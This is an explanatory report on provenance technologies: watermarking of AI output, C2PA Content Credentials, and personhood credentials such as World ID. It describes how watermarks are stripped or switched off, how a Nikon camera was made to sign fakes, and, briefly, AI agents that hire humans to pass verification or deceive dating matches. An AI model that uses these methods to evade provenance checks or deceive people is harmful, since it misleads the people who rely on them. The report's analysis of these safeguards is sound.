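Digital signatures could in principle resolve this dilemma, because the key used to check them doesn't help anyone forge them. But the signature has to be embedded in the content itself, since people can easily strip metadata.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* does this for text. The software signs an opening stretch of the text, then hides the signature in what follows. To hide each bit of the signature, it lets the model write a short group of words and calculates a 0 or a 1 from them. If the result matches the bit, it keeps the words. Otherwise, the model writes another group. This takes two attempts per bit on average. A reader's software can recover the bits and check the signature with the public key.

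A 512-bit signature takes about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, if every four tokens carry one bit. A few edits can destroy it unless the designer adds error-correcting bits, which require more text. Using a signature makes the watermark very difficult to forge and lets anyone check it, but also makes it easier to remove. Fairoze and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image watermarks.

Zhao and colleagues propose pairing an exact test with a tolerant one. A signature could also serve as the exact test, with an ordinary watermark as the tolerant one. A forged watermark alone would then not be enough to blame a company, but it could still discredit a real photograph, because a missing signature doesn't show that the photograph is real.

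### Turning the mark off in open-weight models

Users can switch some watermarks off instead of having to remove them afterwards. The invisible watermark in the image generator Stable Diffusion comes from the example script for running the model, according to *When AI Eats Itself* (2024). Someone who downloads the model and runs it with a different script gets unmarked pictures.

Text watermarks have the same weakness, because they are applied in the random draw, not built into the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that makes the draw and can switch it back to ordinary random numbers.

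Developers can instead build the mark into the model. For image generators, they can retrain the part that turns the model's internal representation into pixels so that every picture carries the mark. People then can't simply switch the watermark off, but someone with the model's parameters can retrain or replace that part. So a law that requires developers to release models with marking turned on can't ensure that every copy keeps it on.

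Unmarked open-weight models also make other companies' watermarks easier to remove. Zhang and colleagues used open models much weaker than the watermarked ones they were attacking, because suggesting small changes is easier than writing a good text from scratch. A person can write a text with the best commercial model and then use a free one to remove the watermark. Preventing this would require marking weaker models as well as the leading ones.

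### Is a breakable mark still useful?

Defenders of watermarking reply that most people who misuse AI are careless. For example, fact-checkers found the SynthID mark still in the fake pictures of Mitch McConnell and Shabana Mahmood.

Some people who attack watermarks accept part of this argument. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and can help developers keep AI output out of their training data. The developer who claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID called it good engineering, meant to "raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother". *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself explained how people can defeat its text watermark.

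The extra effort deters some people more than others. At two to five minutes per picture, removing the marks from 10,000 images with UnMarker would take roughly 330 to 830 hours on one powerful processor. That could slow down a small spam operation, but it would hardly hinder a government or a fraudster who needs only one convincing picture. For text, the effort is close to zero, because a student can paraphrase an essay with free software in seconds.

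Breaking a watermark can also quickly become easier. The first person to do it may need expertise and weeks of work, but once someone has turned the method into a simple program, anyone can use it. Even careless users, who now leave watermarks in, could then remove them easily.

How much watermarking helps therefore depends on how many people who misuse AI remove the mark. These people are difficult to count because a detector cannot distinguish a fake that has lost its watermark from one that never had it.

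## What do signed provenance records prove, and do they reach viewers?

A signed provenance record shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't show that a picture is truthful. A valid record can also be wrong. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Few viewers see these records. In November 2026 only about one in 185 lead photos on major news websites carried a record under Content Credentials, the main open standard. Social platforms often remove the records from files that people upload.

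Content Credentials grew out of two 2019 projects. Adobe founded one for creators who wanted to claim authorship of their work, and Microsoft and the BBC started the other to counter false news. The two combined in 2021 as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) (Wersényi and Koech's *Content Credentials* (2026)). The coalition's steering committee includes Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony, and TikTok joined it in July 2026 (The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026)).

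### From the camera to the reader's phone

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. When the camera saves the file, it also writes statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. These can include the camera's model, the time and the place. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) gives "Digital capture sampled from real life" as one of the stock descriptions.

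Another assertion contains the file's hash, a short number that software calculates from the file's contents. The camera lists all the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. Because the claim includes a hash of each assertion, verification will fail if someone changes the recorded time from noon to midnight. An outside service can add a signed timestamp, so viewers don't have to trust the camera's clock. The assertions, the claim and the signature form a manifest, which the camera stores in the file.

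The manifest also includes a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. Software that verifies the manifest then checks the C2PA Trust List to see whether the certificate comes from a recognised source. To get its products accepted, a manufacturer has to put them through the coalition's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. The programme checks that a product follows the standard and meets security requirements.

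Back at the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photo. This changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the changes, names the original photo as an "ingredient", and keeps the camera's manifest alongside its own. The camera's signature doesn't directly cover the picture readers see, so they have to trust the editing program to have checked the original and recorded the changes accurately.

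Neither manifest names the newspaper. Since version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, the main signatures have come from hardware and software instead of people and organisations, as IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) explains. The newspaper can add a separate statement of its identity and sign it with its own certificate, which costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose but doesn't judge whether their reporting is good or true.

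The newspaper's website then makes smaller copies of the picture for phones. Each copy is a different file with a different hash, so the newspaper has to sign every one.

When a reader verifies the picture, the software recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the trust list. It should also check whether the certificate has expired and whether the issuer has revoked it. If every check passes, the reader can see which camera took the picture, what the editor changed, and which newspaper published it.

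However, the phone normally won't run this check unprompted. IPTC (2026) says software doesn't show Content Credentials by default. To see them, readers need a browser extension, a checking website such as IPTC's Origin Verify, or a platform that displays them. LinkedIn, for example, puts a small "cr" symbol on pictures with a valid record.

### What a valid record leaves open

The flood picture could pass every check and still mislead. The photographer might have flooded the street with a fire hose, or the newspaper might have signed a false caption. The software that reads the record only extracts what the signers stated and checks that nobody has altered it. It doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI.

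A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Every statement in the record could be accurate, since the camera did capture light from a real object. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026), the company's software can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat picture on a screen, but only for still images.

An accurate record can also make an honest picture look suspicious. Adobe's programs automatically add an AI label when someone uses certain generative tools, and users can't turn the labeling off. *The New York Times* has told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). The newspaper warned them that some features use AI in ways users may not notice, and that the metadata could then identify their photos as AI-generated.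 The full list of edits might show that a change was trivial, but only to readers who can open it.

An image's provenance record can contradict its watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* presents images whose valid records attribute them to a human, while their watermarks identify them as AI-made. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result. A tool that ran both could at least warn the viewer about the contradiction.

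### How a Nikon camera signed a fake

All of this assumes the signing device works properly. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software for its Z6 III camera that added Content Credentials, as part of a service still in beta. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that he could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his method.

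Horshack had two Z6 IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the signing camera and chose its multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an existing one from the card. He selected the unsigned picture as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on, which made it black, so the combined image looked just like the unsigned picture. The camera signed the combined image, which then passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

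The mistake was in Nikon's software, which would sign a combined picture without checking whether all its parts came from a signing camera. Horshack hadn't broken the cryptography. The signature was genuine, and the file had not changed since the camera made it.

In the following weeks he got the camera to sign the AI image of the flying pug. He converted the image into Nikon's raw format, inserted the data into a file from his second camera, and used the multiple-exposure trick again. This was worse than photographing a screen, because the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, without the glare or distortion that might reveal a photographed screen.

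Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch. Pictures signed with those certificates would no longer count as proof of provenance, even if the photographer had done nothing wrong. Nikon couldn't have used timestamps to exempt the genuine pictures, because the flaw had been there from the first day.

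Even this didn't stop false signatures. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's pictures still passed unless he made the software check for revocation, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make that the default.

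Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, a year after the launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The case is somewhat reassuring about how quickly a company can respond, but Horshack had disclosed publicly what he had done, and someone who wanted to pass off a fake as a news photo would have kept quiet.

### Is the standard itself secure?

Nikon's mistake was in one camera's software, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard itself has problems. They analyzed its core protocols using formal methods, which means describing the rules mathematically and testing whether they guarantee what the designers promise. They concluded that the system doesn't meet its claimed security goals and is too unreliable for high-stakes uses.

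Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a review of such systems, relays their warning that relying on the standard too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. It also cites a commentary from the research organisation RAND that warns against promising too much security from provenance systems. Engineers may be able to fix a flawed protocol, but no protocol can establish that a signed picture is truthful, so companies would still have to be careful about what they promise.

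IPTC, which promotes the standard to news organisations, is more confident. It says recent versions have fixed problems in the early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the conformance programme vets products before the coalition trusts them. It also points out that the underlying cryptography has protected online banking for years, and that American and allied government agencies have reviewed the technology. The U.S. Department of Defense supported Content Credentials in guidance published in January 2025, but it also called the field of provenance standards "nascent and rapidly evolving".

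These replies don't settle the matter. The cryptography also worked in Horshack's camera. Vetting should catch some mistakes like Nikon's, but it can't correct a weakness in the rules that every product has to follow. For now, a valid record is good evidence for a picture desk that also knows the photographer and can ask for the original file, but weaker evidence when a stranger sends the picture and a lot depends on it.

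### Who attaches records

Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that can sign pictures. Most are expensive models for professionals, and Canon's system is specifically for news organisations. On 2 December 2026 Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers, who can use it to share the results of an authenticity check as a web page (Pageau (2026), in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*).

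Phones matter more because they take far more of the world's pictures. Google's Pixel phones support Content Credentials, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds them to pictures edited with AI. Apple is taking an interest in content authenticity, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). If iPhones signed every photo, the share of real pictures with a record could rise quickly.

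OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach provenance records to their AI output, but people can easily remove them by accident. The Decoder found that right-clicking a video made with OpenAI's Sora and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without the record.

Some broadcasters sign their journalism. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC. At an IPTC meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its work, and a Japanese broadcaster disclosed that it had been using the standard for a year. That month, the British government began a trial on some of its own content (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*).

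IPTC's monthly crawl of news sites is a better measure of C2PA's adoption than a list of participants, which can make the standard look more widespread than it is. The crawler visits a selection of major news publishers around the world and downloads the lead photo from up to 20 recent articles on each site. In the run of 1 July 2026, it analysed 6,845 images and found a C2PA record in 15 of them, or 0.22%.

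IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists OpenAI as the signer of six of those 15 images, IPTC of four (all on its own website), Adobe of three and the design company Canva of two. No camera manufacturer appears as a signer, though a record from Adobe's software may contain an earlier one from a camera. On these news sites, then, a record was more likely to indicate that OpenAI's tools had made or altered a picture than that a camera had taken it. Two of the 15 failed the check, one because the certificate had expired and the other because something had changed the file after signing.

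By 1 November, 0.54% of 7,350 images had a signed provenance record, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*, more than double the share four months earlier. That is about 40 pictures across 477 news sites in 122 countries, so a reader could still look at a hundred news photos without coming across a record.

The crawl can't show whether publishers never added records or lost them later. But in September 2026, 89% of the images had no embedded metadata at all, not even a photographer's name, which suggests that removal is a large part of the problem. Publishers can fix this if they want to. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, none of *USA Today*'s images carried a credit in a 2019 survey, but 95% of the newspaper's lead photos did in 2026.

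### What social platforms keep and show

Most people see pictures and videos on social platforms, so a record has to survive the upload to reach them, and it often doesn't. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that it carried a record of its creation by OpenAI's generative AI. They then posted it with the default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

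All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a notice they had to click to find in the video's description. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Andrew Jenks, who chairs the coalition, replied that users must be able to see how content was made and that the industry had to keep improving its methods.

The *Post* used only one clip, so its test can't show how often each platform labels AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger tests on five platforms. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos, and the platforms labelled 169 (33%). In March 2026 it posted more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines Indicator's results with IPTC's account of which companies' content each platform recognised.

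| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google put the information in a signed C2PA record, but they used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta used an unsigned metadata tag, which LinkedIn didn't read. Instagram seemed to read Meta's tag but not the signed records. IPTC suggests that AI companies include both the signed record and the tag.

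So a platform could score 67% by recognising everything from two of the three companies and nothing from the third. A missing label may therefore reflect only which AI tool someone used. The test was also easy, because nobody had tried to remove the metadata.

Since then, YouTube has started labeling AI videos automatically, even if their creators don't disclose them (The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). Meta plans to use C2PA metadata to tag Instagram pictures that came from a camera, according to a Verge report on the site techyes. The March figures may therefore be too low for today's platforms. But Rubinlake describes a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms automatically took in files with C2PA records.

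### Why platforms remove records

A platform can destroy Content Credentials while trying to save space or protect users' privacy. It typically makes several smaller, compressed copies of each picture, and the software that does this may discard all metadata to reduce file size. Removing metadata also protects users who don't realise that a photo of their child contains the location of their home. IPTC says the coalition deliberately made records removable because forcing every program to keep them could cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

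If a platform compresses a picture, leaving the metadata in place doesn't keep the record valid. The picture no longer matches the old hash, so the check fails, as it did for one of the 15 images in IPTC's crawl. To keep a valid record, the platform has to add a manifest that lists its own changes and sign the new copy. That takes more work than deleting the record, and it makes the platform responsible for what it signs.

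A platform can also read a record when someone uploads a file, display a label, and then discard the record, as LinkedIn does. Viewers can click on LinkedIn's "cr" symbol to see who signed the picture, but the displayed copy no longer contains the record, so they can't check it with another tool and have to trust LinkedIn that it was valid. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records without showing them to users.

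### Finding a lost record again

Publishers can store a copy of the record in an online registry and watermark the picture with an identifier. If a platform strips the metadata, a checking tool can read the identifier from the pixels and look up the record.

A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture. Software calculates it from the picture's appearance and stores it in the registry. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays similar after compression or modest cropping, so the tool can calculate the copy's fingerprint and search the registry for the closest match.

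A recovered record describes the file that the newspaper published, not the copy on the reader's phone. The copy's hash won't match the one in the record, so the signature can't show whether someone has only compressed the flood picture or has also added a body floating in the water. IPTC suggests storing a small version of the original with the record. Readers can then compare the two pictures and may notice if someone has copied the watermark onto a different picture. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* calls for research into displays that distinguish high-confidence provenance signals from weaker ones. A record recovered this way should count as weaker than one that is still attached and valid.

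The registries are also hard to search. Watermarking companies keep their methods secret, so a checker may have to run the picture through each company's service in turn to look for its mark. One proposal is to add a second watermark, with a published design, that only identifies which service to use. Adobe's TrustMark could do this, but its design is public, so attackers can easily remove it. It therefore mainly protects against accidental loss.

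### Privacy and the safety of journalists

A record that lets viewers trace a picture can also help a government or a criminal trace the person who took it. The time and place in the record might reveal which protester was standing at a particular window. Even if the record contains no name, anyone can tell that pictures came from the same camera if it signs them all with the same key. One photo published under the photographer's own name could then reveal who took the anonymous ones.

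The coalition acknowledges some of these dangers in its own study of possible harms, which Kaye and Dixon quote. The study says that using tools based on the standard "may result in human rights violations" and that state actors could abuse the system. It also lists loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech.

The coalition's main safeguard is letting people choose whether to use the standard and whether to withhold some details. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as "global, opt-in, adoption" that respects privacy and human rights, and the standard lets people redact some sensitive details, such as a location. Kaye and Dixon object that companies may build products that override these choices. They add that users can't redact every kind of statement, and that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. IPTC concedes that many tools don't yet support redaction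 well.

People are also less free to leave records out if others treat a missing record as a bad sign. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. That would put pressure on everyone to use the system, including people who leave records out for their own safety. It would also be poor reasoning at present, because only 0.54% of news photos carry records. Even if no fake ever carried one, a missing record would raise the odds that a picture is fake by only about half of one percent.

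IPTC recommends that newsrooms use "clean slate stamping". Before publishing a picture, the newsroom removes all of the picture's existing records, then adds a new one with its own signature and only the details it is willing to publish. Photographers can then identify themselves to an editor without being named publicly. This probably protects sources better than redacting a few fields, because it also removes the camera's signature. But that signature was the part of the record that didn't depend on the newspaper, so readers now have only the newspaper's word that the picture is genuine.

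## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Personhood credentials are meant to let account holders prove they are human without revealing who they are. The cryptography for this works, so people can show a website that they are on a list of enrolled humans without revealing which one they are. It is harder to stop people from enrolling twice, and harder still to tell whether the person who enrolled is the one now using the account. World ID, the best-known system, scans people's irises. It had about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, and authorities in several countries have ordered it to stop collecting data or to delete data it had already collected.

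### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential in August 2024. An issuer may give each eligible person only one credential, and it must be impossible for anyone to link its uses to each other or to the holder.

Without a limit on how many credentials each person can get, a credential would show only that some human had once applied for it, and one human could apply a thousand times. Many kinds of online deception depend on volume. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. One fake account praising a policy has little effect, but 5,000 that seem independent can make a fringe opinion look popular. Suspending them achieves little if their operator can open 5,000 more the next day.

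If a site accepts only one account per credential, an operator who wants 5,000 accounts needs the credentials of 5,000 people. The limit also applies to humans who run false personas by hand, as poorly paid workers did long before language models.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, because Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers. Someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a site that accepts all three. Adler and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff, since three accounts are far less useful to a swindler than a hundred.

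### The cryptography, with small numbers

*Anonymous credentials* (2026) uses a nightclub as a rough comparison. The doorman checks your ID and gives you a plain wristband, and the bartender then serves you without learning your name. A personhood credential also has to stop you from using it twice in the same place.

Suppose Maria enrols at a government office. Her phone picks and stores a secret number, 7. It then calculates 2⁷, which is 128, and divides that by 23. The remainder, 13, is Maria's public key. An official checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds 13 to a public list. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret number from the public key.

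Maria wants to join a forum. A public rule turns the forum's name into a number, say 9. Her phone raises 9 to the power of her secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. The result, 4, is her code for the forum. If a dating site's name turns into 12, her code there is 16.

Anyone could make up a code, so the phone must prove that Maria's code comes from the same secret as a key on the list. It can do so in three steps:

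1. The phone picks a throwaway number, 6, and sends the forum the remainders of 2⁶ and 9⁶, which are 18 and 3.
2. The forum replies with a random number, 5.
3. The phone calculates 5 × 7 + 6 = 41. Powers repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it subtracts 33 and sends 8.

The forum now checks two equations, comparing remainders:

2⁸ = 18 × 13⁵ (both sides leave 3)

9⁸ = 3 × 4⁵ (both sides leave 13)

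They hold because the phone used the same 7 to make the key and the code. The forum doesn't learn the 7, because the throwaway number hides it. A phone without the secret could pass only by guessing the forum's number before sending its first message. With numbers this small it would sometimes succeed, but with the much larger numbers used in practice the chance is negligible. This is called a zero-knowledge proof because the forum learns that the phone has the secret and nothing else.

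The forum still knows which key is Maria's. The phone can hide this because anyone who chooses the random number can fake an answer for any key. It runs the proof for every key on the list at once, honestly for Maria's and with fakes for the rest. The phone may choose the random numbers for these proofs, but they must add up to the one the forum sent, so it can't choose the last number freely or fake that answer. The forum can see that at least one answer is genuine, but not which.

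That would be slow for a list of millions, so large systems use more compact proofs. According to Worldcoin (the project's former name), in World ID the phone calculates the proof and sends it straight to the app that asked for it, and the code depends on the app and the action.

If Maria tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces 4 again and the forum turns her away. The forum has a 4 and the dating site a 16, and they can't tell that both codes belong to one person. The government office knows that 13 is Maria's key, but it can't calculate either code without the 7.

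This protects only the credential. The two sites could still connect Maria's accounts if she gives both the same email address or if they recognise her browser. Parity, a company developing a system of this kind, warns that network data and patterns of behaviour can also connect a person's accounts. Maria also needs other people on the list, because she is anonymous only among them.

### What the 2026 framework adds

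Adler and colleagues described what a credential should do and sketched how to build one. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turned those goals into precise definitions. In this approach, cryptographers first describe an imaginary go-between that does the job perfectly and never leaks anything. They then show that an attacker gains no meaningful advantage by attacking the real protocol instead of the go-between. The paper also gives efficient protocols that meet its definitions, which cover unlinkability and resistance to people with several identities.

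They also added a second kind of credential, which people issue to each other to record a relationship or a real-world meeting. A personhood credential shows that someone is a distinct human, but a swindler can hold one too. With relationship credentials, a stranger could show that other enrolled people know them. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* describes a proof that both sides of a relationship belong to the same community of verified people, without identifying either. A group of swindlers could still vouch for one another, so the proof's value depends on who vouched.

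This mathematics cannot prove that each key on the list belongs to a different person. If an official takes a bribe to enrol Maria twice, both of her credentials will pass every test.

### How an issuer can tell who has already enrolled

Government documents are the easiest place to start, because states have already verified many people's identities. An issuer can record that a tax number has been used to enrol without recording which credential that person received. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which software can check more reliably than a photo of a document. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes relying on the identity data that EU law already requires member states to keep unique, so that nobody has to enrol again. But some people have two passports, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document.

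Nearly everyone has a face, irises and fingerprints, but a biometric issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even a tiny error rate can exclude many people. A system that confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of newcomers as duplicates if 18 million people were enrolled. With eight billion enrolled, it would turn away almost every newcomer, and would need an error rate about a thousand times lower to bring wrongful rejections below 1%. A stolen scan is also a lasting problem because, as Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) points out, people can change a password but not an iris.

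Some systems have people vouch for each other, which requires no documents or scanners. In BrightID, existing members vouch for new ones, while Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a video of the applicant's face, according to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but it doesn't reliably show that they haven't enrolled before, since a person could get one credential through colleagues and another through a football club. These systems have also stayed small, and Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022.

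If everyone meets in person at the same time, organisers can prevent people from getting more than one credential without checking documents. At a "pseudonym party", people gather at the same hour in different towns and each leaves with one credential, because nobody can be in two places at once. The organisers don't need to know any names, but they have to repeat the event to enrol new people, and anyone who is ill, at work or far away misses out. Ordinary appointments are more convenient, but the issuer then needs documents or biometrics to recognise someone who comes back.

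*The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes comparing such different methods by how much it costs to get a false identity past each one. Worldcoin's *Proof of personhood* similarly advised developers that a phone number was enough to protect something worth a few cents, but not a $250 promotion, because cheats could profit by getting extra numbers.

### World ID: from free tokens to office scanners

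OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID. The project launched as Worldcoin in 2023 and gave people cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned. Some critics are suspicious of Altman's two roles because OpenAI's products add to the problem World ID is meant to solve. Adler and two of the co-authors also worked at OpenAI, though their paper says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

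To enrol fully, a person looks into a white sphere called the Orb. According to the company's own account, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the eyes and face, checks that they belong to a living human, and calculates an iris code to find out whether that person has enrolled before. The company says the Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. The copy on the phone can't catch someone who returns with a new phone, so the system must also keep some protected form of the iris codes elsewhere.

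World ID has three levels, and only the highest requires an iris scan by a device called an Orb. For the others, users take a selfie or submit a government ID. Each company decides which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. "Verified with World ID" can therefore mean that someone had an iris scan or only took a selfie, which is much weaker evidence because AI can produce a convincing one.

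By the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, up from six million in July 2024. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. According to a press release on Business Wire, people have used World ID more than 450 million times, or about 25 times per sign-up. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* mistakenly gives 450 million as the number of users. Only about 0.2% of the world's population has signed up, so a stranger's lack of a World ID is practically no evidence of whether they are human.

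In April 2026 World announced new or expanded projects with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck. Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, and DocuSign was testing whether World ID could show that a human was behind a signature. World also introduced a tool that lets musicians reserve tickets for verified humans.

The company laid off staff in June and then published a new plan that focuses on business customers. Apps will pay to verify people, and verification will be free for users. The plan doesn't mention the founders' earlier idea of paying everyone in the world a basic income in Worldcoin.

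World now sells World ID for Zoom, which became available to all of Zoom's business customers on 18 October. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how it compares a person's Orb photograph, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the person's picture. World offers to put Orbs in its customers' offices so that employees can enrol. Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck are among the first to try it. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had already bought World's tokens, so those two firms are not wholly independent customers. World launched tools for banks at the same time but did not name a bank that uses them.

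### Why regulators stopped the scans

Torpey also summarises the main orders against the project:

| Place and date | Order | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive |
| Kenya, May 2025 | Delete biometric data collected in the country | The project had obtained consent by offering tokens |
| Philippines, October 2025 | Stop processing data | Tokens were an "undue influence" that made consent invalid |

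Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also halted scanning, though some governments have since lifted their restrictions. World said it would appeal the Philippine order, Biometric Update reported.

The Kenyan and Philippine objections concern payment, so World could in principle answer them by no longer offering tokens. But an employee whose boss installs an Orb in the office may not feel free to refuse either. Hong Kong's objection is more fundamental because it would apply even to people who gladly volunteered. If an issuer can count people using their existing documents, it needs a good reason to scan their eyes.

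Humanity Protocol, a palm-scanning rival of World based in Hong Kong, has given up on proving only that people are human. The company says it has issued more than eight million IDs. It now wants people to use them to prove their age, residence or right to work, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*. The change suggests that many businesses want to know more about their customers than whether they are human.

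### A human enrolled, but who is typing?

A valid proof shows that somebody enrolled and that their secret is being used now. A bot could be using the account while the enrolled person is asleep.

Renting out credentials is probably the most serious threat, because the enrolled person cooperates. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if sites don't limit how often people can use a credential. Workers would verify one account after another and hand them to bots, much as CAPTCHA farms solve puzzles for a fraction of a cent each.

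A market for similar work already exists. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a website where AI agents and their operators hire people. One advertisement offered $15 to anyone in the United States who would create an email account and use it to register with a verification service. It had 15 places and drew 87 applications. Another offered $60 an hour for posing as an invented professional in job interviews and at work.

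If people charged $15 to verify an account for someone else, 5,000 accounts would cost $75,000. That would make many spam campaigns unprofitable, because they earn very little from each account. But a $15 fee would hardly deter a romance fraudster who needs one account and hopes to take $20,000 from one victim. Credentials therefore protect a site as a whole better than they protect an individual user from a particular stranger.

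Adler and colleagues argue that the limit on credentials makes them expensive to rent, because people with only one will be reluctant to part with it. Their own privacy rule weakens this argument. It gives each site a different code, so someone banned from one site can still use the others. A person who never intends to use an American dating site therefore loses nothing by selling their place on it.

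Theft is easier to limit. An issuer can make credentials expire after a month, so that a thief has to keep stealing them. It can also let victims cancel a stolen credential and get a new one, but an issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which credential can't tell which one to cancel. If an issuer replaces credentials too readily, dishonest people will claim a theft to get a second one.

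Checking the user's face makes a stolen or sold credential harder to use. Worldcoin's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* calls face authentication critical to preventing the theft and sale of World IDs. The phone compares a new selfie with the picture taken by the Orb, so someone who steals the phone should fail the check. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design in which a protected cloud server makes the comparison instead. The server would see the raw face data, which the phone-based check keeps on the device.

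Neither version stops willing sellers or coercion. A seller can show their face whenever the buyer needs it, a trafficker can hold the phone up to a captive's face, and a government can order its employees to verify accounts for a propaganda campaign. The website receives the same proof whether or not the person acted freely.

The checks are also infrequent. One successful match keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Someone who takes over the account during that time could appear with the badge. More frequent checks would reduce this risk, but people would have to interrupt their work more often to take selfies.

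Many people will hand their accounts to an AI without any criminal help. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who verifies a dating profile and then lets an AI agent use it to deceive his matches. They argue that he can do this with one profile but not with hundreds, and that the site could look for signs such as activity at all hours and ban him permanently if it catches him. This is a fair defence of credentials as a limit on scale, but it doesn't help the woman who matched with him and took his badge to mean that a person was writing to her. Some people will also want to declare that an agent acts for them, which requires a different kind of proof.

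### Exclusion

Sites that require a credential will turn away people who can't get one. Refugees may have no documents, and older people may struggle with the app. A person who changes citizenship might lose a credential that depended on it.

Adler and colleagues reply that several issuers using different methods could reach more people than any single issuer. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and that some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get. Nobody would have to use a credential, and Soliman, a co-author, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that services can let people choose.

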